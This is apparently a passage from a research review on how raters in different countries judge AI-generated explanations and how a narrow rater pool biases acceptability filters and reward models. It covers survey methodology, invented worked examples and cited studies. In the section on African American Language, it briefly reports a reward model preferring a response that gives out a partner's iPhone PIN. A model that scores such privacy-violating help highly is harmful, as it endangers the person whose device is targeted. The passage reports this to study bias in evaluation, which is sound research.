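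People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Oh and colleagues cite a study in which Chinese and Japanese raters favoured the midpoint of a scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. A yes-or-no vote has no midpoint, so raters with a lukewarm opinion have to pick one answer. If lukewarm raters in one country tended to vote yes more often than those in another, the two countries would have different thresholds for a yes vote.

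### Trust in a humanlike chatbot

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which 3,500 people chatted with a version of GPT-4o in their own languages about everyday topics such as food. In the first study, which covered ten countries, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot's human-likeness at 3.98 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

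The difference is large, but the researchers split the countries into two groups after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the gap. Participants also had different conversations, so they were not rating the same text.

The second study, run in only six of the countries, tested trust. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot had humanlike features, such as a name, emojis and an uneven response speed, and whether it was warm and sociable. Participants then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to it in a game with real rewards. Across the six countries, people entrusted almost the same amount to the most and the least humanlike versions.

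The effects appeared to vary by country. Humanlike design raised self-reported trust among Brazilian participants, while humanlike features without the added warmth lowered it among Japanese participants. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the effects depend on culture, but they describe the country results as exploratory, with only about 100 people per version in each country. They estimated the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries, or 108 effects. Even if the design had no effect anywhere, about five would be statistically significant by chance at the usual threshold.

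If the effects in Brazil and Japan are real, they show how opposite differences can disappear in an overall average. The study provides little evidence about explanations themselves, though, because the ones in the GPT-3 study had no name, emoji or personality attached.

### Group averages and individual raters

Two groups can differ on average even when knowing a person's group barely helps predict their judgement. If 60% of people in one country and 50% in another would accept an explanation, a survey of 1,000 people in each would easily detect the gap. But for individuals drawn equally from both countries, always guessing "yes" would be right 55% of the time, and knowing each person's country wouldn't improve on that, because "yes" is already the best guess in the first country and no guess beats 50% in the second.

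With a wider gap, such as 60% against 40%, knowing the country raises the share of correct guesses only from 50% to 60%.

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that individuals resemble their group's average. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographic information helps predict how individual annotators label toxic comments. Adding this information did not significantly improve models that already learned from each annotator's own labels.

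Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, found that demographic details can worsen a language model's predictions of how people label text. They asked five fairly small models how a person with certain characteristics would label a text, and compared the answers with real annotators' labels on five tasks. The models generally did best with one to three characteristics and worse with a full profile. On the POPQUORN politeness ratings, four of the five did best with no demographic information. Telling one model the rater's race reduced its agreement with the ratings from 0.35 to 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. These results may partly reflect the models' stereotypes, so they don't prove that demographics contain no useful information.

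People who share a background can also disagree completely. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) focused on the 50 cases in which native Arabic speakers disagreed most about the cultural appropriateness of AI responses. Each had received both the lowest rating, 1, and the highest, 5. Raters on both sides nearly always gave coherent reasons but applied different criteria. Because these cases were the most extreme, they don't show how common such disagreement is, but they do show that one Egyptian rater can't represent all Egyptians, let alone all Arabic speakers.

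This evidence is a good reason not to choose explanations for a user by nationality alone, but a much weaker reason to dismiss concerns about the rater pool, because an acceptability model has to predict an audience's average judgement. In the 60% and 40% example, most of a large panel would almost certainly accept the explanation in the first country and reject it in the second.

The GPT-3 study's strict test rule, which requires all three raters to say yes, would magnify the 20-point difference in individual acceptance. Three randomly chosen raters would all say yes about 22% of the time (0.6³) in the first country and about 6% (0.4³) in the second, so an explanation would be more than three times as likely to pass in the first.

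The evidence on prediction also mainly concerns attributes such as age, gender and race. Only one of the five datasets Kamruzzaman and colleagues used recorded the annotators' country, and it was a survey about emotions.

### Which items divide groups

Studies of hate speech show most clearly that group differences depend on the item being rated. *Multi3Hate* (2024) compared how people in five countries labelled memes. Americans and Germans agreed on 83% of the memes about religion and 73% of those about LGBTQ+ people. Americans and Chinese agreed on only 42% of the memes about LGBTQ+ people.

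Differences between countries can be real but modest, even on a contested subject such as hate speech. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared how people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, South Africa and Singapore labelled the same English-language posts. When the researchers mixed annotators from all five countries into random groups, the groups' labels matched 81% of the time on average. Labels from the United Kingdom and Singapore matched about 77% of the time, and those from South Africa and Singapore about 74%. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance, but they amount to only four to seven posts in a hundred.

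British labels matched American and Australian ones slightly more often than the random groups' labels matched each other. The GPT-3 study admitted workers from all three countries, but not from Singapore. If ratings of explanations follow the same pattern, a few British and Australian raters would have added little variety to a mostly American pool.

These studies suggest that differences between countries are largest when an item touches on a contested moral or political question or can't be interpreted without knowing a local custom. They seem smaller for everyday requests. Differences in how strictly people rate style are common but modest, at least within the United States.

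No one has measured how much groups differ when they rate explanations of commonsense answers, so these comparisons are inferences. On most explanations, like the one about the auditorium, groups probably differ about as much as they do on the everyday requests. On explanations that rely on a custom, such as the one about Black Friday, they probably differ about as much as they do on the items about tipping and weddings. Commonsense quizzes seldom include anything as divisive as the memes.

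The number of questions that depend on customs is also unknown, and may be larger than a Western reader would notice. Oh and colleagues cite an estimate that 28% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, require culturally sensitive knowledge. The share could be higher or lower for commonsense questions, which differ from those in MMLU.

Even a real difference could be hard to detect. Suppose one commonsense question in ten depends on a custom, and two countries reach different verdicts on 30% of those, the rate in Huang and Yang's specially chosen pairs. Those disagreements would affect only 3% of all questions. An overall agreement figure would barely change, although the filter could be choosing the wrong explanation on 30% of the questions where culture matters.

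## Testing whether two groups of raters really differ

Anyone with an acceptability dataset can ask people elsewhere to judge the same explanations and see whether their verdicts differ. The explanations from the GPT-3 study are public, so a researcher could compare raters in the United States with raters in Lagos without generating new ones. Collecting two sets of votes and finding a gap between them is easy, but interpreting the gap takes more planning.

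### Setting up the comparison

The researcher should start by naming a target population narrow enough to recruit, such as "adults in Lagos who would use a homework app in English". "Nigerians" is too broad because people within a country vary so much. Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, compared how people rate the empathy of machines in Chinese and in English. Their 200 Chinese participants all lived in mainland China, but the 200 people who answered in English lived in 20 countries, and 167 of these people were in the European Economic Area. A difference between the two groups is therefore hard to attribute to any particular culture.

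Both groups should judge the same explanations at about the same time, under the same recruitment and screening rules. This means collecting new American votes as well, because the existing ones are about five years old and do not show which country each rater lived in.

The test should draw equal numbers of questions about local customs, people's conduct and physical facts, and report the results for each kind separately. A random sample would waste many votes, since perhaps only a few questions depend on where the reader lives. People from both countries should sort the questions, because an American may not notice that a question about finding a good deal depends on a custom. Each question should keep all five of its candidate explanations, since a filter has to choose among them.

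The raters should read the explanations in the language that the app's users will read. Using English is convenient but can hide differences between groups. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009), a study of business students in 16 countries, cites earlier findings that answers vary less between countries when everyone fills in the questionnaire in English. People may adapt to the culture they associate with the language, or choose neutral answers because they are less sure of their English. Harzing and colleagues randomly gave students in each country a questionnaire in English or in their own language. A researcher in Lagos could do the same with English and Yoruba.

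Schmidmaier and colleagues had several translators work independently and others translate the results back into English. A panel of bilingual experts then combined the versions, and one statement needed a second panel. The experts rejected a Chinese word for "sympathised" because it often implies pity. "Acceptable" could cause similar trouble, since a translation closer to "tolerable" sets a lower standard than one closer to "satisfactory". In a study that Harzing and colleagues cite, people rated the strength of the English words "good" and "very good" at 74 and 87, but the equivalent Japanese words at 91 and 101.

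The explanations are harder to translate than the instructions. A translator may tidy up a clumsy explanation, and raters in the second country would then judge a better text. The researcher can check for this by randomly giving bilingual raters either the original or the translation. If they accept one version more often, the translation has changed the item.

Raters should also be instructed to say whether they personally find the explanation acceptable. In *Influencing Preferences for Different Types of Causal Explanation of Complex Events*, students preferred simpler explanations for less sophisticated audiences. Raters who imagine different audiences could therefore vote differently even if they have the same taste.

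Finally, the researcher should mix in control items, explanations that are clearly good or clearly bad. A good one might be that people carry umbrellas to stay dry, and a bad one that they carry umbrellas because umbrellas have handles. A few people from each country should confirm beforehand that the controls are clear-cut.

### A gap in averages can mislead

Suppose Americans accept 57.5% of the explanations and people in Lagos accept 35%. A filter trained on American votes might still work well in Lagos. The invented figures below show how often Americans and two other possible groups accept four explanations (W to Z) of the same answer and two controls.

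| | Americans | Stricter group | Group with other preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly good control | 96% | 90% | 96% |
| Explanation W | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Explanation X | 65% | 40% | 80% |
| Explanation Y | 50% | 25% | 65% |
| Explanation Z | 35% | 15% | 35% |
| Plainly bad control | 12% | 5% | 12% |
| Average of W to Z | 57.5% | 35% | 57.5% |
| Rank correlation with Americans, W to Z | – | 1.0 | 0.4 |
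| Best choice for a filter | W | W | X |

The stricter group accepts everything less often than the Americans do, including both controls, but ranks the explanations in the same order, so the difference is one of threshold. A filter should return W for both groups, because each is most likely to accept W.

The group with other preferences has the same average as the Americans and judges the controls the same way, so a researcher who compared only averages would find no difference. But the two groups rank the explanations differently. A filter trained on American votes would give this group W, which half of its members reject, even though 80% would accept X.

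Threshold differences don't change which candidate is best, but they still matter for other purposes. A developer who advertises that 80% of users accept the filter's choice would be wrong about the stricter group. A system that shows an explanation only if most people would accept it should show explanations to that group less often.

The controls help distinguish strictness from carelessness. A stricter group accepts fewer good controls and fewer bad ones. People who click at random accept fewer good controls but more bad ones, because both acceptance rates move towards 50%.

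When calculating rank correlations, the researcher should leave out the controls, because nearly everyone ranks them first and last. Including them in the example would raise the correlation for the third group from 0.4 to 0.83. The researcher should also calculate the correlation separately for each question and then average the results. Otherwise, two groups can seem to agree just because some questions have better explanations than others.

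Even if two groups have identical preferences, their acceptance rates won't correlate perfectly, because chance affects every rate. A fair benchmark is the correlation between two random halves of the American sample. If those halves correlate at 0.7, and an American half also correlates at 0.7 with an equally large group from Lagos, there is no sign that the Americans and the Lagos group rank explanations differently.

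### Habits of answering

A threshold difference may have little to do with explanations. A response style is a tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the question. The commonly studied ones include agreeing readily, choosing the ends of a scale and choosing the middle. Harzing and colleagues found that the share of middle answers fell from 21.2% on a five-point scale to 13.2% on a seven-point one, and that countries differed less in how often they gave them. But the surplus of agreement over disagreement hardly changed, from 57.6 to 56.9 percentage points. (The two scales went to different students a few years apart, so the comparison is not exact.)

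Because a yes-or-no vote has no middle or extremes, the main concern is raters' tendency to agree readily. Preliminary evidence from van de Vijver and van Hemert suggests that this tendency has a small but systematic effect on survey answers. It probably would not produce the 22.5-point gap in the example, but it could produce a gap of a few points.

The GPT-3 study's screen may have had the opposite effect. An empty box counted as a no, so raters in a hurry tended to reject. Separate "yes" and "no" buttons would make both answers take equal effort.

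A common remedy is to adjust each person's ratings for their own average and spread. Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, using ratings from 361 people in Argentina, Italy and Japan who listened to music that an AI model had generated to suggest tastes. The adjustment removed substantial differences between the countries' average ratings, but differences in the pattern of ratings remained. Italian and Japanese listeners mostly described rough, dissonant excerpts as sour, while Argentines described them as bitter.

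Spanio and colleagues' adjustment sets every person's average rating to zero, which makes every country's average zero too, whatever caused the original gap. It would have erased the gap even if listeners in one country really heard less taste in the music, so it can't support their conclusion that much of the original difference came from how people used the scale. The surviving difference between sour and bitter is better evidence of a real difference between the groups, because a general habit of giving high or low ratings can't explain it.

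*CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) found something close to a pure threshold difference. In the study, 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria rated chatbots in simulated conversations. Nigerians gave the highest ratings, and Indians gave higher ones than Americans and Britons. But raters' reactions to companion-like behaviour, such as using terms of endearment, did not differ significantly between the four countries. On average, such behaviour slightly lowered ratings, and the effects were so small that differences between countries would have been hard to detect. The data also can't show whether Nigerians use rating scales more generously or simply think better of chatbots.

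### Does "acceptable" mean the same thing?

Measurement invariance means that a set of questions measures the same thing in each group. Researchers usually test for it in three steps, each stricter than the last:

- **Configural invariance:** the same questions go together in both groups.
- **Metric invariance:** each question is equally closely tied to the underlying opinion in both groups.
- **Scalar invariance:** people with the same underlying opinion give the same ratings, whichever group they belong to.

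Researchers need scalar invariance to compare averages. If it fails, one group may score higher on a question without having a higher opinion.

Schmidmaier and colleagues found reasonable support for all three in their ten statements about a machine's empathy, although one measure of fit was slightly outside the recommended range. This did not explain what the differences between their groups meant. Participants watched a video of one of four systems. The Chinese and English groups rated the two that behaved empathically similarly, but the Chinese group rated the two plain apps much higher than the English group did. On the statements about emotional responsiveness, the gap between the groups' medians reached 52 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

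The researchers offer three possible reasons. Chinese participants may avoid very low ratings, the two recruitment companies may have supplied different kinds of people, or the absence of empathy may mean something different in the two cultures. Their data can't distinguish between these reasons. A test of explanations also needs both good and bad controls, because with only the empathic systems the researchers would have found no difference.

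This test needs several questions about the same opinion, so it can't be used on a single yes-or-no question. The researcher could also ask whether the explanation supports the answer, whether it contains enough information and whether the rater would be satisfied if a friend gave it. Acceptability might correlate with detail in Lagos and with good grammar in the United States. That would mean either that the two groups understand the word "acceptable" differently or that they value different things in an explanation. The researcher can't tell which from statistics alone, but might find out by asking some raters to explain their votes.

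### One at a time and side by side

The researcher should randomly assign half of each country's raters to judge explanations one at a time and the other half to choose between pairs. Choosing between pairs largely removes the effect of how strict a rater is, because even a strict rater has to pick one. Harzing and colleagues found that ranking generally produced less response and language bias than rating. In *Response Styles and Personality Traits*, He, Bartram and colleagues studied a personality test that, for the same reason, makes people choose between options.

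Comparing pairs can't replace votes on single explanations, because a rater may prefer one of two explanations and still find both unacceptable. Wiegreffe and colleagues partly solved this by including the options "both equally good" and "both equally bad" in their side-by-side comparisons. These options recover some information about what raters find acceptable, but they also allow a rater's general strictness to affect the results again.

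The format can also affect whether a national difference appears. The American and Malaysian students' preferences differed only when they could compare explanations, so a study that uses just one format might reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

If raters in Lagos and the United States accept single explanations at different rates but choose the same ones from pairs, the difference is probably in how good an explanation must be for them to accept it. If they choose differently from pairs but rank explanations alike when they see them one at a time, their preferences do differ, but users who see only one explanation may never notice. The case for separate filters would be strongest if the two groups ranked explanations differently in both formats, because each group would then be better off with a different explanation even when it saw only that one.

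### Agreement within and between groups

Another way to look for a group difference is to compare pairs of raters. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, set out a framework for this. Agreement within a group measures how far two of its members give the same verdicts, beyond what chance would produce. Agreement between groups does the same for pairs with one rater from each. Dividing the first by the second gives what they call the group association index:

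index = agreement within the group / agreement between groups

An index near 1 means that raters agree with the other group about as much as with their own. If both kinds of agreement are high, nearly everyone agrees. If both are low, the task may be vague or the explanations hard to judge. If raters in each group agree more with each other than with raters in the other group, that indicates a real group difference.

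In the invented example, the Americans' agreement with one another on W to Z is 0.115 (Krippendorff's alpha). Their agreement with the stricter group, on a similar measure, is 0.108, so the index for the Americans is about 1.1. Their agreement with the group that has other preferences is only 0.046, which gives an index of 2.5. A difference in threshold can therefore raise the index a little, and a large one could raise it more, so the researcher still needs the rank correlations to identify the cause.

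The index can also exceed 1 because one group votes less consistently. Suppose agreement is 0.5 among Americans and 0.3 among people in Lagos, and the two groups have the same underlying opinions. Under a simple model of random error, agreement between the groups would be about √(0.5 × 0.3), or 0.39. The American index would be 1.3 without any difference of opinion, but the Lagos index would be below 1, so the researcher should check both indices.

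Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the framework to ratings of offensive social media posts by 4,309 people in eight world regions. Agreement was 0.143 among North Americans and 0.110 between them and everyone else, giving an index of about 1.3. The index was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa and 1.22 for Western Europe. It was 1.00 for the region centred on China because agreement was equally low, at 0.087, within the region and with outsiders. Raters over 50 in that region had an index of 2.2, so a region with an index of 1 can still contain a subgroup whose members agree with each other more than with outsiders.

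Prabhakaran and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether an index could be due to chance. A researcher would shuffle the labels "Lagos" and "United States" among the raters thousands of times, keeping each rater's votes together, and recalculate the index each time. If only one shuffle in a hundred gives an index as high as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Standard tests that treat every vote as independent would find too many differences, because one person's votes tend to resemble each other.

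### How many raters are enough

That resemblance greatly reduces what a large number of votes is worth. The design effect measures by how much. If each rater casts m votes, and the correlation between one person's votes is r, then:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

The 14 SNLI raters cast 15,000 votes, about 1,071 each. A modest assumption is that r is 0.05, which means that individual acceptance rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points if people accept half of the explanations on average. The design effect is then 1 + 1,070 × 0.05, or 54.5. Dividing 15,000 by 54.5 leaves about 275 effective votes, so for estimating how often a population accepts explanations, the data are about as informative as one vote each from 275 people.

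More votes from the same raters would barely help. However many they cast, 14 people can't supply more than 14/0.05, or 280, effective votes.

The required number depends on the size of the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 60% and 50% acceptance, using the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs this many independent votes per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 384

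If each rater casts 20 votes and r is again 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. The researcher then needs about 749 votes per group, which takes 38 raters. Twenty raters per group would also be enough if each cast 1,071 votes, but using 18 fewer raters would then take more than 21,000 votes per group. With the same r, two groups of 14 could not reach the target however many votes each rater cast.

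Smaller gaps take many more people. Detecting 55% against 50% would require about 153 raters per group at 20 votes each.

These calculations assume that all raters cast the same number of votes. In the GPT-3 study, a few people did most of the work, which makes the true design effect larger. The calculations also treat the chosen explanations as the only ones of interest, so generalising to new questions would add uncertainty. Finally, r could differ between countries, but a researcher can estimate it from any dataset that records who cast each vote.

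The biggest limitation is that the calculation uses average acceptance, so it detects a difference in thresholds more readily than a difference in rankings. To find a ten-point gap on one particular explanation, the researcher would need about 384 different people per country to judge it. Looking for a pattern across many questions is more practical. For example, 300 people per country could each cast 20 votes, enough for 20 votes on each of 300 explanations of 60 questions. At the GPT-3 study's rate of four cents a vote, the pay would total $240 per country. Each acceptance rate would still be rough, with a standard error of about 11 points near 50%, but the average rank correlation over 60 questions would be much steadier.

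Simulation is the best way to check whether such a plan is large enough. The researcher assumes a ranking difference of a plausible size, generates thousands of artificial datasets with that difference, and counts how often the analysis detects it. Spanio and colleagues estimated by simulation that they needed about 80 people per country to detect a medium-sized effect of the taste the music was meant to suggest.

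### How the test can go wrong

Many problems leave recognisable signs in the data, as long as the researcher has planned for them.

| Problem | How it shows |
|---|---|
| One group is careless | It rejects more good controls and accepts more bad ones |
| One group agrees more readily | It accepts more of everything, including bad controls, but chooses the same explanations from pairs |
| The translation changed an explanation | Bilingual raters accept one version more often than the other |
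| The recruitment companies supply different people | Two samples from the same country, one from each company, differ |
| Raters dispute the answer itself | One group rejects all five explanations of a question |
| A few busy raters dominate | The result changes when the researcher leaves out one person |
| The votes are too few to rank explanations | Two random halves of the same group correlate poorly |
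| The researcher tried many subgroups | The subgroup that stands out in one half of the data does not stand out in the other |

Finding no significant difference is also easy to misread as evidence that the groups are alike. Suppose the researcher recruits 38 raters per group and finds a gap of two percentage points. The margin of error is about seven points either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from five points in one direction to nine in the other. The researcher should decide before collecting votes how large a difference would matter, then claim that the groups are alike only if the results rule out a difference that large.

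## What a narrow pool does to the trained model

If two populations judge explanations differently, a filter trained mostly on one will make predictable mistakes about the other's judgements. We can calculate the size of those mistakes, and when they change the filter's choice, with simple arithmetic. Reward models learn from people's choices in much the same way, so studies of them provide some evidence of whether this happens in practice.

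### An average weighted by votes

Suppose the rater pool contains two groups. Group A casts a share w of the votes and accepts explanation x with probability p_A(x). Group B casts the rest and accepts it with probability p_B(x). The chance that a random vote is a yes is then:

P(x) = w × p_A(x) + (1 − w) × p_B(x)

Let q be the model's predicted probability of a yes. Training penalises the model by −log q for each yes vote and by −log(1 − q) for each no vote, so the average penalty is −P log q − (1 − P) log(1 − q). This is lowest when q equals P, so with enough votes the prediction tends towards the weighted average of the two groups.

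The model can't do better for either group because its input includes the question, the answer and the explanation, but not who is judging them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's judgements but is missing from the model's input.

Subtracting each group's true acceptance rate from the average gives the model's errors:

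error for A = (1 − w) × (p_B − p_A)

error for B = w × (p_A − p_B)

Each group's error is the other group's share of the votes times the gap between the two groups. If group A casts 90% of the votes, group B's error is nine times as large as group A's.

The shares count votes rather than people, so one busy rater can outweigh several occasional ones. A small group can also be missing altogether. Fourteen raters trained the SNLI filter. If 10% of eligible workers belonged to group B, a random selection of 14 would include nobody from that group 23% of the time.

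*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same weighted average for reward models, which learn from choices between pairs of responses. It also proves that a single reward model must differ from a group's own preferences by a minimum amount, which grows as the group's share of the data shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive.

### Choosing between two explanations

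The invented figures below show how often each group accepts explanations X and Y of the same answer. Group A casts 90% of the votes.

| | Group A | Group B | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts X | 90% | 50% | 86% |
| Accepts Y | 70% | 85% | 71.5% |
| Model's error on X | 4 points too low | 36 points too high | – |
| Model's error on Y | 1.5 points too high | 13.5 points too low | – |

The filter picks X, which suits group A. Half of group B rejects X, although 85% of them would have accepted Y.

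Requiring three raters to agree, as the GPT-3 study did in its tests, keeps X ahead of Y but widens the gap between them. Three random raters from this pool would all accept X 64% of the time (0.86³) and Y 37% of the time (0.715³). Training on majority verdicts also keeps X ahead, but it exaggerates the pool's opinion. At least two of three raters would accept X 95% of the time, so a filter trained on those labels would overestimate group B's acceptance of X by 45 points instead of 36.

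Adding a few people from group B wouldn't change the choice either. If w is group A's share of the votes, the two averages are equal when 0.5 + 0.4w = 0.85 − 0.15w, which gives w = 0.636. The filter switches to Y only when group A's share falls below 63.6%. Group B can still be a minority at that point because its preference for Y (35 points) is stronger than group A's preference for X (20 points).

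A reward model trained on pairs loses some of that information about strength. If everyone in group A chose X over Y and everyone in group B chose the reverse, X would win whenever group A made more than half of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training on pairs ranks responses by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to the alternatives, however slight or strong the preference.

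They illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the grant information is worth 10 points to the poorest 20% of customers and nothing to the rest, while the other content is worth 1 point to everyone. The grant information has the higher average value, 2 points compared with 1. But 80% of customers choose the other content, so the reward model scores that content higher, and the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

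### A small lean becomes a uniform style

A filter returns the candidate with the highest score, however small the margin. If group A made up 64% of the pool, the pool would accept X 75.6% of the time and Y 75.4% of the time, and a filter that had learned these averages exactly would return X every time. A real filter makes errors, so its choices would vary when the scores were this close. But if the pool accepted one candidate several percentage points more often than the other, the filter would return that candidate most of the time.

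The effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose one explanation in five is written in a certain style, and the filter slightly favours that style among candidates that are otherwise equally good. With five candidates per question, at least one has the style 67% of the time, so the style's share of the explanations that users see rises from 20% to 67%. With 20 candidates, it rises to 99%, even though the raters had only a mild preference.

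This matters for explanations because judgements of their quality evidently depend heavily on features of the text itself, which can recur from one question to the next. Versions of the GPT-3 filter given only the explanation achieved over half of the full filter's gain on both datasets.

### Why the test score stays high

Developers usually test a filter on votes from the pool that trained it. In the example, X does better on this test, passing the unanimity rule 64% of the time. If three raters from group B voted instead, X, the filter's choice, would pass only 12.5% of the time, while Y would pass 61% of the time. Collecting more votes from the original pool would only make the 64% estimate more precise.

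An experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues shows the same thing in a trained model. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of human raters with different preferences, and varied how many raters from each group contributed to the training data. They tested how often a single reward model agreed with each group's choices between two responses, where guessing would give 50%. The last column below averages the two accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training data, as an ordinary test set would.

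| Majority to minority in training | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Accuracy on the training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

The model's accuracy for the minority fell from 70.4% with equal groups to 42.0% with the most lopsided data, which is worse than guessing. A developer who saw only the last column would miss this drop and think the model trained on the most lopsided data was as good as the one trained on equal groups.

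Most of the drop occurred by the time the majority was twice as large as the minority. Real populations probably differ less neatly than two groups GPT-4 was told to imitate, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to what would happen with Americans and Nigerians. The experiment does confirm that a test score can stay stable while the model fails badly for one group.

### When a generator learns from the score

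A developer can also use the scores to train the language model that writes the explanations. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for the result:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

β sets how strongly training favours explanations with higher reward. Suppose the language model starts out writing X-like and Y-like explanations equally often, and the reward is the logarithm of the odds that the pool accepts an explanation. The odds are 0.86/0.14 for X and 0.715/0.285 for Y, so the odds for X are 2.45 times those for Y. With β at 1, training raises the share of X-like explanations from 50% to 71%. With β at 5, the share rises to 99%.

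After that, almost none of the candidate explanations resemble Y, so a developer who later recruited raters from group B could show them little except variations on X.

Chakraborty and colleagues demonstrate this on a small scale with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which they trained to write film reviews. In the preference data, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and the other 20% wanted short ones. The model trained on the combined data wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. Short positive reviews would have pleased both groups, because the majority was indifferent to length.

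### Whose opinions reward models match

Several studies have looked for leanings in reward models that developers use. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open models on 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages that added up to 100. Elle then compared these with the percentages of people in each of 60 demographic groups who had chosen each answer. The closer the two sets of percentages were, the better the model matched the group.

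How closely a model matched respondents overall depended mostly on the model. In a second dataset, PRISM, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models, where 1 is perfect. But the order of groups, from best to worst matched, was largely similar across models. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67 across all groups in the Pew data. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.42 for levels of education and 0.30 for ethnic groups.

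These rankings are too similar for each model's leanings to be random. But the best-matched people were from the American South and had less formal education, nearly the opposite of what we would expect if the models had simply absorbed the views of typical participants in studies of AI explanations, who tend to be well educated.

The method may partly explain this, because a reward model that gave every answer a similar score would produce nearly equal percentages, which would match any group with widely spread opinions. The models are also old, since Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024. The study is good evidence that different reward models can share a lean, but it can't show that the lean came from the raters.

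Elle also tested prompts that specified whose views the models should represent, for instance by describing a person's sex or income. This had little effect, and most models matched the groups better without it. A developer probably couldn't adapt a filter trained on Americans' judgements to Nigerians just by adding "the reader is Nigerian" to the input.

### Reward models and African American Language

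*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied the form of a text instead of its opinions. The researchers took 1,843 prompts from a standard test for reward models, each with a better and a worse response. They used a program to convert the prompts and responses into African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They then checked whether 17 reward models still gave the better response the higher score.

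All 17 reward models were less accurate on the texts converted from mainstream English, by four percentage points on average and seven at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For example, one model correctly preferred a refusal when a prompt in mainstream English asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone, but it preferred a response that gave out a PIN when the prompt was changed to "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

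The models also scored converted responses lower than the originals, and they scored mainstream replies higher even when the prompt was in African American Language. This evidence is weaker because the converted texts were somewhat unnatural, and a reward model might mark down odd-sounding text in any variety of English. In earlier tests of part of the conversion program, speakers rated it 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

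A comparison of human-written texts supports that doubt. Six of the 17 models significantly preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred the African American one, and two showed no clear preference. This comparison also has problems, because the texts were mostly social media posts without a prompt, which reward models aren't built to score.

Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the data used to train reward models, and they suggest that this partly explains the drop in accuracy. A narrow pool of judges could plausibly have this effect, though the shortage could also come from who wrote the prompts and responses.

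The result may matter for acceptability models because grammar correlated most strongly with acceptability in the GPT-3 study. "What my partner iPhone PIN?" follows the rules of African American Language, but a rater who doesn't know those rules sees a missing verb. If raters treat dialect as bad grammar, a filter trained on their votes could learn to reject good explanations in African American, Indian or Nigerian English.

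This is an inference, and it may not describe the 2021 filter, whose choices didn't depend on grammar alone. The candidate explanations would also rarely have differed in dialect, because GPT-3 was imitating explanations by a few researchers. The risk would be greater if someone used the filter to grade explanations written by people, such as students' answers.

### Speakers and opinions from other countries

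*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compares two base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with chatbots that developers made from them, to examine how training changed the models. Developers usually turn a base model into a chatbot in two stages, training it first on example conversations and then on preferences between responses.

In one test, models had to guess a secret word from conversations in which one player helped another guess it. The players were from the United States, India or Nigeria. The base models guessed correctly only 5% to 8% of the time, with a gap of about one percentage point between the countries' varieties of English. After training, the gap was as large as 17.1 points. One version of Mistral improved by 29.3 points on American conversations, 20.3 on Nigerian ones and 15.2 on Indian ones.

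Every group gained, but Americans gained most. The base models nearly always failed, which left little room for a gap between groups, so the tiny gap at the start doesn't show that they treated everyone equally. Most of the change came from the example conversations, and training on preferences added little, so the choice of raters seems to have mattered less here than the choice of examples.

Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers with surveys from seven countries. Training moved the models closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Before training, Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian than to American answers, and afterwards it was 3.5 points closer to American ones. Its position relative to Germany and Australia didn't change significantly.

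Of the four chatbots, only Llama 2 Chat was trained on people's preferences. The other three were trained on preferences from GPT-4 and showed similar trends. This kind of shift therefore doesn't require a narrow pool of human raters, although GPT-4 may have passed on preferences it learned from people.

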